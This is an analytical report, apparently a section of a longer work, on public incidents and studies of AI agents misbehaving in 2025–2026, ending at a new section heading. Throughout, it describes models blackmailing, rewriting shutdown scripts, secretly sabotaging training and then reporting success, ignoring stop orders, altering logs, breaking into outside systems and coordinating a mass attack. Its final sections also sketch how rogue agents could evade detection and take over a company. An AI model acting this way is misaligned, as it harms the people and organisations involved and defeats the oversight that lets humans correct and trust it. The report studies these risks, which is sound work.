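Anthropic's first study of what it calls agentic misalignment, in June 2025, put models in charge of email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Ground News' *Anthropic says evil portrayals of AI were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts* gives a blackmail rate of 96% for Claude Opus 4. The scenario encouraged blackmail about as strongly as possible without asking for it, by combining a threat, a deadline and a secret with few other options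 that might have worked.

Later results from this test are hard to interpret. Anthropic says its models have stopped blackmailing people in these tests, starting with Claude Haiku 4.5, according to The Jerusalem Post. But Anthropic declined to report full results for that model because its output had so often mentioned being in a test, according to an Anthropic passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted when the model came out.

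Palisade Research's shutdown tests, first published in May 2025, put less pressure on the models. Each model worked through a series of maths problems and learned partway through that the computer would shut down when it asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 often rewrote the shutdown script so that it could carry on. It did so in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had told it to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions explicitly told it to. In most of the 79 runs, o3 may therefore have seen shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its work and had no reason to think anyone would mind. The 7 runs in which it disobeyed an explicit instruction are more worrying.

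*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tested models on more realistic office work. One scenario is set in a fictional research project at Google DeepMind. An AI agent has objected to an experiment because it would remove a model's ability to say that it withdraws consent. The project lead overrules the agent and restricts its posting rights. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the training job would alert people, who would restart it. The model instead swapped a file the job needed for one full of zeros, so the training ran normally but did nothing, and then reported success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked directly.

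The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, secretly made an unauthorised backup of a model in one run. The other ten models never interfered covertly, but most sometimes blocked or altered the job without permission and then told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 runs.

A model that never sabotages the job in 20 runs could still have a true sabotage rate of up to about 16%. Lynch and colleagues also found the scenario by searching for failures and adjusting it against a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the comparison is unfair to those two. Twelve of Gemini's 20 runs included a remark that it might be in a test. Gemini covertly sabotaged the job in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is too small a difference to show that suspicion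 of a test caused the sabotage.

In another of their scenarios, a startup founder was misleading investors about how much money the company had left. In some runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped the founder hide a payment. In one run, it leaked the facts to a lawyer, then warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop acting. The agent ignored an order to stop, even if many people would sympathise with it.

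### Have these behaviours left the laboratory?

Cases of AI agents resisting being stopped have already appeared in public. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collects cases that users posted on X, formerly Twitter. In one, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, an operator revoked an agent's access to the chat service Discord, and the agent took over a second agent's account to keep posting. Nobody staged these situations, but the evidence for each is mostly a screenshot and the user's account.

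In the same study, Shaffer Shane and colleagues give no example of a model copying its own weights to a place its developer does not control. The closest cases are agents that started other agents. Gemini, running in a mode that allowed it only to plan, reportedly launched a second agent with permission to edit files. An agent named JARVIS created a helper named VISION without asking, because it had too much work. The study classifies both as self-replication, but starting another agent only requires access to a model that someone else is already running.

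### 698 incidents on X

The study, by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, is the largest attempt so far to count such behaviour in ordinary use. The researchers searched for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They found 3,391,950 posts. A cheap AI model, told to keep anything doubtful, discarded the obviously irrelevant ones and left 183,420. The researchers often call these transcripts, but at this stage they were only posts that might contain evidence of misbehaviour.

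Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each post from 0 to 9. To count, a post needed a score of at least 5, which required a screenshot or transcript showing behaviour that looked misaligned or covert, with an ordinary mistake being the less plausible explanation. A claim without evidence scored 2. The researchers told the model to choose the lower score when in doubt and to exclude experiments. In total, 895 posts passed, and merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents.

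To check the scoring, two human experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and the model's agreement with their combined judgement was 0.77. These are respectable figures, but they show only that the model scores posts much as an expert would. Neither the model nor the experts could tell whether a user had left out an earlier instruction that made the agent behave as it did.

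The total depends heavily on the pass mark. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a pass mark one point higher would have left 182. Only 30 scored 7 or more, the level at which the behaviour should concern a sceptical expert. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that had proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After the maintainer rejected the change in February 2026, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. Its owner later shared its instructions, which did not ask for anything like this.

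"Scheming-related" is also a broad label, covering misalignment without any concealment and concealment without clear misalignment. Some cases involve both. Claude once wrote itself a message approving the launch of a website, launched it, and told the user that the approval had come from the user. xAI's Grok spent months inventing ticket numbers and review queues for edits that a user had submitted. But the study's examples of harm also include the Amazon outage, which looks more like an accident. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that poor understanding of instructions could explain the most damaging cases, and they found nothing catastrophic.

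Their most quoted result is that the number of incidents they counted rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, which is far too large a rise to be chance. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold. The ratio of the two is about 2.9, but this is not necessarily how much misbehaviour grew after allowing for the growth in talk about it.

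It is only a rough correction. The growth in incidents that reach X is the product of three things:

growth in incidents = growth in agent use × growth in misbehaviour per use × growth in the share that people post

Dividing by 1.7 removes the effect of people's willingness to report if the volume of posts depends only on that willingness. Even then, the remaining factor of 2.9 could reflect more use, more misbehaviour per use, or both. If people had used agents three times as much in the last month as in the first, the rate of misbehaviour per use would not have risen. Use certainly grew, since companies released several new coding agents during those five months, and OpenClaw, free software that gives an agent broad access to a user's computer, appeared in November.

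Dividing by 1.7 could also remove too much, since part of that rise in posts may itself reflect agents misbehaving more. The result also depends on the divisor. Negative posts about AI in general rose only 1.3-fold, and dividing by that gives nearly 4. Settling this would require knowing how many times agents could have misbehaved and didn't, which only the companies that run them could supply. But the dates matter more than the growth rate for estimating the gap, and the study leaves little doubt that cases of agents knowingly overreaching in ordinary use were public by early 2026.

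### The 44 cases in METR's catalogue

METR took almost the opposite approach, describing a small number of cases in some detail. Its catalogue held 44 incidents as of June 2026. METR picked 18 of them as the most interesting of the 100 or more cheating solutions from its own capability tests. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on three of its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Companies that took part in the assessment supplied the last two anonymously. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes more than how its models behave.

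The severity scale rates incidents by the oversight needed to catch or stop the agent, not by how much harm they did. The lowest of the four tiers covers agents that stayed within the bounds of the task. Agents that got around routine security or monitoring rank higher, and the top tier is for agents that could resist an active human investigation or an attempt to shut them down. An AI grader, Claude Opus 4.7, then ranks the incidents within each tier. It ranks overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

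This makes the scale useful for estimating the gap, because the top tier is close to what an AI would need to escape control. An agent that wipes a company's database may rank low despite the damage if anyone glancing at the logs could have stopped it, and may rank below an agent that does no damage but quietly gives itself a password it doesn't need.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 combined overreach with deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that might have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught all 44. METR warns that it relies mostly on what companies report and cannot rule out much more severe incidents that they missed or did not disclose. It also picked the cases by hand, so the catalogue cannot be used to estimate how often such incidents occur.

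### Agents on other people's systems

Most of the cases so far harmed only the person who had set the agent to work. In 2026 agents began to act against outsiders, and the matplotlib maintainer was an early target. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems in three tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January 2026. All four happened in hacking exercises where Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude had some reason to think the targets were imaginary, so these are weaker examples of knowing misbehaviour than the word "break-in" suggests. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.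 The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports, includes a report of an agent that broke into a real company's application and stopped once it recognised that the target was real.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its Claude Mythos 5 model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took a couple of such actions, and that the institute saw signs of new and possibly deceptive behaviour. The institute had not expected anything this severe. It published its account on 4 August.

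The exercises in these cases asked for hacking, but Claude has also taken unintended actions in more mundane work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts these actions into four groups. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic describes the impact as minimal and considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

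Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. On 18 July it landed on a page about an unsolved murder and used a police tip form to claim that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby at the time. The page contained no description of a suspect. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Bonifacic (2026), in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, found no sign that the tip had diverted police resources. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

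It is debatable whether this counts as a misalignment event. The instructions told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid filling in forms. An agent that treats every page as practice material might have sent the tip without considering that a detective could read it. However, Claude invented a witness in a murder case, and a model able to write that message could very likely have worked out that nobody at Anthropic wanted it sent. The cases in which Claude worked around a paywall or a limit on its own tool are less ambiguous, because it met a restriction and got past it.

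Other developers' models have done similar things. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a public log of agents' activity on the internet, includes an October report that Grok 4.5 and several models from the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu tried to register with the US Environmental Protection Agency and get past bot checks while working on public benchmarks. The investigators did not establish that any attempt to pass the checks succeeded. The AI Incident Database also lists an OpenAI agent that reportedly got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal without authorisation while doing research.

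### The dates, and which order they settle

The table gives the earliest clear public case of each kind. "By" marks a date that an older or less noticed case could make earlier. In the July 2025 case, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database despite an instruction to change nothing. Users first learned of it on X.

| Kind of event | Public | Case | Had researchers staged it? |
|---|---|---|---|
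| Reward hacking without understanding | December 2016 | OpenAI's boat-race program | No |
| Knowing reward hacking | By March 2025 | OpenAI model that planned to rig its tests | No |
| Self-copying in a test | December 2024 | Apollo Research's replacement scenario | Yes |
| Sabotage of a shutdown in a test | May 2025 | Palisade Research's maths problems | Yes |
| Overreach in ordinary use | By July 2025 | Replit's coding agent | No |
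| Retaliation against an outsider | By February 2026 | Blog post attacking the matplotlib maintainer | No |
| Break-ins to outside systems | July 2026 | Hugging Face; three Claude cases | The exercise, but not the real targets |
| Copying its own weights outside a test | No case in these collections | | |

These kinds of misalignment became public in roughly the order of the ladder, but self-copying in staged tests appeared a few months before the first clear case of a model knowingly reward hacking. Models had probably been cheating knowingly for some time, although nobody had yet published the models' reasoning.

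Showing that an event came first also requires evidence that no dangerous AI existed when it became public. Here, a dangerous AI is one that could permanently escape human control. In its assessment of February and March 2026, METR judged that agents could not yet have made a rogue deployment hard to shut down. If that is right, reward hacking, self-copying and shutdown resistance in staged tests, and overreach in ordinary use all became public before dangerous AI existed. The minimum gap is then 15 months from Apollo's first tests, a year from models knowingly reward hacking, and about eight months from the Replit case. The true gaps are longer if no dangerous AI has appeared since the assessment.

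The break-ins of July 2026 came after that assessment, so it cannot show that they preceded a dangerous AI. The public has not yet seen a model copy its own weights out of a company's control without someone staging the opportunity, and the first such case could come before or after the first dangerous AI.

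## What did the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face show about the distance left?

Ajeya Cotra, one of three outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, felt that it was more than halfway from ordinary reward hacking to an AI takeover, which is one of the boldest claims about how little of the gap may be left. Others saw mainly a company that had failed to secure its tests. Part of the dispute is about thresholds. The lower one here is the ability to set up a rogue deployment that is covert and hard to remove. The higher one is the ability to take over an AI company, and then the governments and armed forces that rely on it.

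### From an impossible exercise to a break-in

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. It begins on 7 July, when OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each exercise gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data that proves it got in. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the exercises are unintentionally impossible, because the flaw is too limited for an attacker to reach the data.

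About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack were copies of OpenAI's unreleased research model, which was unusually persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Their instructions were to use only the specified flaw, with a warning that any other method would fail.

Many of the agents with impossible exercises looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they all downloaded software from the same internal repository. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its exercise was impossible found that it could leave notes there and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

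Less than an hour after the first message, an agent proposed a way to work out the answer to any exercise without breaking into anything, and another agent soon confirmed that it worked. OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted these answers, so the agents could have submitted them and stopped. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also review their work and reject any answer obtained the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not included.

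Dozens or hundreds of agents worked together on each of the larger projects. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own exercise so that the others could learn from it, and coordinators pressed reluctant agents to run them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents altered records of their own actions, apparently as small tests.

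The attack on Hugging Face began as a minor part of this research. Agents looked for private data there that might include other attempts at the exercises and so reveal how the scoring worked. On 10 July, one of them found working login credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents got into Hugging Face's servers and began to spread. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in, and about 700 took part overall. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Some had no particular use for the data and joined because it might help the group.

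Cotra discussed the findings in Patel's podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, published in September. The investigators searched about 1,200 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. They found about half a dozen, all of which decided against it. One reasoned that it had no user to notify, although by then the agents had internet access and could have sent an email.

Early on 12 July, most of the agents stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process shut them down, since the agents had not been expecting to run out of budget. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible for the attack, so the stop was not a response to it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

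### What the investigators could not examine

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI restricted the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from the last week of that period. On the second visit, they checked their transcripts against the message board and found that they had transcripts from only about 30% of the agents involved. OpenAI then gave them a much larger set, which accounted for over 90% of the activity on the board. Cotra told Patel that the investigators understood the big collective projects only on the third visit.

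Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. They also found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, so it might have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated those agents were.

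OpenAI could also remove confidential information. It allowed only thirty word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning and withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators say that nothing OpenAI removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. Wijk and colleagues also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting choices, though they stand by their findings.

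The limits on the investigation's scope matter more for estimating the gap. The investigators did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances, or how training had produced this behaviour. They could not run the research model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. Anyone who extrapolates from the attack to something worse has to guess the answers to those three questions.

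The agreed dates also left out what may have been the most serious part of the incident. According to OpenAI's report, which Patel quotes, agents went on to gain "full administrative access to a research cluster" inside OpenAI by 19 July. Cotra, who knew of this only from the report, had the impression that the agents were very conspicuous and that OpenAI shut them down quickly, but she could not say what they might have done with the access if they had been harder to notice.

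### More than halfway to what?

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra compared the attack with the typical reward hacks of six months earlier. She wrote that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" in terms of the scale of the misbehaviour, cooperation between agents, the ambition of their goals, and deceptiveness.

The change in scale is the easiest to see, since earlier cases usually involved a single agent. The July projects were also more ambitious. Cotra told Patel that a typical cheat used to take minutes, and the most ambitious in METR's assessment of February and March took a few hours. The July projects ran for about five days, and some might have needed weeks to succeed. Agents also worked to get better internet access with no specific plan for it, because it might be generally useful to the group. That looks more like gathering power than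 editing a test does.

The agents cooperated extensively, but there were limits. One agent with a large remaining budget agreed to an experiment that could end its run, writing "Sacrifice rational" in its reasoning, though it thought it had already ruined its own chances by looking at the answer. Another agent had started the series of experiments but backed out when its turn came because it judged the benefit too small. Cotra concludes that the agents would accept a loss when it brought the others a large benefit, but often refused when the benefit was small.

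Deceptiveness towards people had developed the least. The agents worked hard to fool an automated scorer but hardly thought about humans.

Cotra notes that these four dimensions are mostly about propensity. She thinks another jump of the same size could make agents try very hard to maintain a covert, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. Her six-month forecast is about whether they could succeed, which depends on capability. It runs from her post of 28 August 2026 to about the end of February 2027 and covers only the deployment, not a takeover.

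The forecast was still unresolved in early December and may be hard to settle even in March, because an AI could have the ability and never use it, and a deployment that stayed covert would leave no public evidence.

The 50% figure is much harder to use than the six-month forecast, because a fraction of a distance depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover needed a million cooperating agents. Counted in agents, the move from 1 to 1,200 covers about 0.1% of the distance. Counted in multiplications, it covers about half:

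log(1,200) / log(1,000,000) ≈ 0.51

Both calculations are correct. On the second scale, another jump of the same size would bring the group to 1.44 million agents, which makes "another jump like this" sound much further off than it does at first.

Averaging the dimensions would also hide what the July group lacked. Cotra suggests that 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 rogue agents could be enough for an initial foothold. The group was already large enough by that standard, and it cooperated well, but it had made little progress at hiding from people. If a lasting rogue deployment needs both numbers and secrecy, the distance left depends on secrecy, however large the group is.

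Cotra said "feels" and offered the figure as a personal view. Extrapolating from it at a constant speed would put takeover less than six months after the attack, a much stronger claim than she makes. She told Patel she has a wide range of dates in mind for when AI will outperform human experts across the board.

A different measure of severity gives a much milder result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates the attack, along with two other incidents that summer, at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The rating dates from 6 August, before the investigators had published anything, and a single event, even an unprecedented one, will almost always score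 low on a scale of how widespread a behaviour is. Both measures can reasonably rank incidents by severity, but level 2 doesn't mean 40% of the way to disaster, and neither measure has a unit that can be converted into months.

### From a foothold to a takeover

The route to takeover that Cotra describes starts inside an AI company because the computing power and the newest models are there. The July agents had to work within the exercises and budgets OpenAI gave them. If agents like these gained an ordinary employee's permissions, they could launch unmonitored agents without any human knowing and tell them to help with the cheating.

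Those agents would try to recruit each new model the company trained, either by sending it instructions or by tampering with its training data to make it loyal. They could also weaken the systems meant to detect them. Meanwhile, the company would voluntarily hand more of its research and operations to AI, including models the group had influenced. The group might eventually control the company and the development of successor models. If governments and armed forces depended on those models by then, the group could also seize physical power.

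A rogue deployment is therefore a long way from a takeover. If recruitment, concealment, control of the company and the seizure of power each had a 50% chance of success once the previous step had succeeded, a rogue deployment would lead to takeover one time in 16. These odds are invented, and agents at several companies could make several attempts, but they show why a forecast of when a rogue deployment will happen is of little use in predicting when a takeover would.

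Motive may be the weakest part of the story. The July agents were trying to pass an exercise, and it isn't obvious why a group like that would recruit new models and take over a company. Cotra replies that a rogue deployment free of deadlines would evolve, and that it might shift from helping other agents cheat to keeping itself running. That is possible, but the July agents did not have enough time to show it, and some evidence points the other way. The board's busiest coordinator sent agents into Hugging Face partly to find out whether the exercises ran there. When they found no connection, it seems to have lost interest in the attack, whereas an agent that valued access for its own sake would presumably have stayed.

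### Was it a security failure?

Many people thought the attack was easy to prevent. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI model hacks into HuggingFace during cybersecurity* proposed running all of an agent's tools on a machine with no network connection, with one narrow channel for messages to and from the model. The reader called this a five-minute take, but doubted that any complication would be expensive to overcome. The same discussion quotes a TIME report that OpenAI did not by default monitor the system on which it evaluated models.

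OpenAI had also received a warning. Agents were already using the same software repository to leave one another messages when they gained administrator access to it on 26 June. On 4 July they used it so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI paused some tests, installed a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the messages, and approved a restart on 7 July. The agents had a new message board the next day, because leaving notes required only permission to install software. Patel thinks the staff who dealt with the earlier incident knew about the break-in but not about the messages. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* cites a Reuters source who said monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether those cases were linked to the attack.

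Specialists already knew about the danger. A Harvard security researcher interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) said that colleagues at Harvard had long been calling for stronger sandboxes. The researcher understood why OpenAI might not want to describe its sandboxes in detail, but argued that outsiders who could inspect them would find more of their flaws.

OpenAI's decisions during training may have mattered just as much. According to Cotra, the company's report indicates that it had trained agents to collaborate through an approved tool. Some training runs also seem to have rewarded agents for using the repository as a message board, and some rewarded attempts to break out of the sandbox. She thinks the fact that the exercises were impossible was a clearer cause than their focus on hacking, because OpenAI also described an agent that broke out during a biology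 task that lacked a necessary tool. Her first recommendation is to remove the training tasks that reward cheating, instead of adding penalties for the cheating the company catches.

If ordinary isolation would have stopped the attack, it shows what agents can do against poor defences but is much weaker evidence of what they could do against good ones. This matters for Cotra's forecast, because whether an AI can maintain a covert deployment depends on how well the computers are guarded. She told Patel that agents would quite likely be able to do it within six months "unless there's a dramatic improvement in the security posture", and that they might be able to do it already. At this threshold, better security at companies can therefore move T_dang later without any change in the AIs.

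Verma (2026) writes in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the companies tightened containment quickly after the summer's incidents. But she argues that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Detection is the most important defence against a covert deployment.

Anyone who thinks this was just a badly run test also has to explain what happened at Hugging Face, which was not running the test. Patel quotes Hugging Face's technical report, which says the agents built a "self-respawning fleet across 11 nodes", and says the company had to wipe and rebuild one of its core clusters. The fleet was far from covert, but it was hard to remove, which METR had not expected of a rogue deployment in February and March. Most of the activity ended when the agents at OpenAI stopped, so the fleet seems to have depended on models that OpenAI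 could switch off.

### The case for control

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) offer the most developed alternative to Cotra's reading in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They see AI as a powerful but ordinary technology that people can keep under control. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI took inadequate precautions, and say that known methods would have prevented the attack. But they think old security practices are not enough for AI agents, and that methods of control will have to improve along with the agents. They are cautiously optimistic that this is possible, given enough money and effort.

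They use "control" to mean limiting what agents can do, whatever the agents are inclined to do, whereas alignment tries to change the inclination. They argue that alignment alone could not prevent such incidents, and that extra investment would achieve more if it went into control. They want research into controlling more capable agents, practical tools built from known techniques, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They also want policymakers to make clear that a company is liable for what its agents do. They see standards for how AI companies govern themselves as a key way to slow the industry down.

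Kapoor and Narayanan also reject the idea that a rogue agent is a catastrophe in itself. They accuse the AI safety community of assuming that rogue agents would lead to an endless list of dangers, and prefer to identify each danger and defend against it. Cyberattacks are the urgent danger, because agents can carry them out without human help. Biological weapons and military AI need their own defences. This challenges the later steps of Cotra's route, because an AI that had taken over a company would still need a specific way to harm or overpower people, and society could defend against each of those ways separately.

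They count the attack as evidence for what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces when their behaviour became widely known. The public reacted fiercely even though the damage was small. If that is the usual pattern, society will get a series of warnings, each a little worse than the last, with time to respond between them.

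In the essay, the authors admit that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to the risks of testing and development, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in an area such as hacking. These errors weaken their optimistic forecast. All their remedies depend on companies or governments adopting them in time, yet the authors were surprised by companies' failure to adopt simple precautions. If AI's ability to hide jumped ahead of its other abilities, as its hacking ability did, that would be at least as troublesome.

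Cotra and her critics agree that the agents barely tried to hide from people. Kapoor and Narayanan treat this as incompetence, which would leave time before agents become able to hide. Cotra thinks it depended on what the agents happened to have read, because they planned their deception around a paper that described an automated scorer. She expects that if they had learned that humans check the transcripts, they would have tried just as ambitiously to fool humans. The same models give people advice about their relationships, so they have a fairly sophisticated understanding of human behaviour.

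A few cases partly support her. During the attack, one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it in a way meant to avoid suspicion. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, reports that in May other OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and made an account that appeared to belong to its administrator. Agents can therefore deceive a person who is directly in their way. But a lasting covert deployment would require them to anticipate, several moves ahead, what a human investigator would look for, and neither case involved that.

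Someone could test the incompetence explanation by repeating the exercises and varying only what the agents read about who checks their work. If agents that expected human reviewers became quieter and tried to tamper with what the reviewers would see, that explanation would be less plausible. OpenAI has shut down the research model, so the test would have to use a different one. Cotra considers the shutdown a mistake for similar reasons.

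She also doubts that the public will get such a clear warning again. The July agents were skilled enough to do something alarming but did it carelessly, and they happened to attack an outside company that noticed. If agents that were careful about what humans could see caused an incident confined to one company's computers, the public might never learn about it in such detail.

### Do human terms mislead?

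At the end of August, Patel published an essay on the attack that shifted the argument from motives to language. According to *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (Wright, 2026), Patel told the story as the rise and fall of three AI "civilizations". Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called the essay "dangerously misleading". *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) attributes the objection to Patel's use of human language for technical systems. Seth did not deny that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things, and he thought the attack underlined the need for much better testing and sandboxing.

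Marcus (2026) agreed with Seth in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Moody thinks that even the word "rogue" unhelpfully makes software sound human and hides other important issues. The risk could still be real, and Archer (2026) writes in the subtitle of *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* that AIs still pose risks.

The objection is strongest when people use these words to predict what will happen next. Calling an agent self-sacrificing suggests a lasting loyalty that it would carry into other situations, such as a plot against its developer. But OpenAI had trained these agents to cooperate, nearly all of them were copies of one model, and many thought they had nothing left to lose. Their behaviour might be a set of trained habits that happened to fit together in this setting, rather than a sign of general loyalty. The model that summarised the transcripts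 may also have made the agents seem more purposeful than they were.

The best argument for describing AI agents in human terms is that doing so predicts their behaviour well. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke (2026) argues that someone who thinks of agents as roughly human-like would expect hierarchies, persuasion and arguments among them, while someone who thinks of them as mere programs needs a new explanation for each. People say that a company wants something without believing it has feelings, and Goedecke thinks they can do the same with AI. Cotra makes a similar argument but warns that an agent's goals may be as unlike a human's as an ant's are.

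She also points out that training could not have rewarded the whole plan directly, since the agents had never attacked Hugging Face in training. They must have combined habits from training with a more general ability to plan. This is a good reply to the view that the agents were only repeating learned routines. It doesn't establish that their goals would last beyond the exercise, and the route to takeover requires goals that do. Even if Seth is wrong about the usefulness of words like "goal" and "plan", Patel's civilisations could still be a poor guide to the next incident.

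### What the next step depends on

The disagreement about motives matters less for the gap than it first appears, because T_dang depends only on capability. The attack is evidence about that date mainly because of what it revealed about skill and security. It showed that agents can organise hundreds of copies of themselves, work towards a goal for days and break into a real company. It did not show whether they could stay hidden from people looking for them.

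The next year should help show which explanation is right. If companies isolate their tests properly and such incidents stop without much change in training, Kapoor and Narayanan will have been right about what was missing. If agents keep finding ways out of well-built sandboxes, the safety margin will depend on whether defences improve faster than the agents do.

If Cotra's forecast is right, the gap for a covert, lasting rogue deployment is at most about seven months if counted from the first news of the attack, or nearly two years if counted from the first clear public case of a model knowingly reward hacking. She gave no date for takeover. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says a loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within the next 1 to 10 years. It notes that the attack did limited damage, but that a similar group might have done far more to a hospital or a bank with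 weaker security.

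## How much misbehaviour becomes public, and how late?

OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, on 11 May 2026, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. The public learned on 11 September that the agents were OpenAI's. That four-month delay is an example of the disclosure lag, T_pub − T_occ. Each month of lag gives the public one month less warning.

Before an event becomes public, somebody has to notice it and recognise that an AI knowingly did something its users or developers would not want. Usually an employee then has to tell managers who can act on it, and the company has to publish it. At each step, events have been delayed or have gone no further.

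### Noticing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its own incident partly by luck. It ran the July hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

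The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, a security tool flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The tool was part of general security monitoring and detected the Tor traffic, not the deception. An agent on an ordinary connection might have continued for longer, though the maintainer's suspicions could also have exposed it. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, so even an organisation whose job is to find such behaviour doesn't know how often it has occurred in its own evaluations.

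OpenAI was slower, and it also found the Hugging Face attack indirectly. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, agents that were by then breaking into OpenAI's own systems set off the alert that started its investigation. OpenAI says those actions played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI would have had to learn about the attack some other way, most likely from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server.

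OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, after studying the attack in detail.

### Recognising

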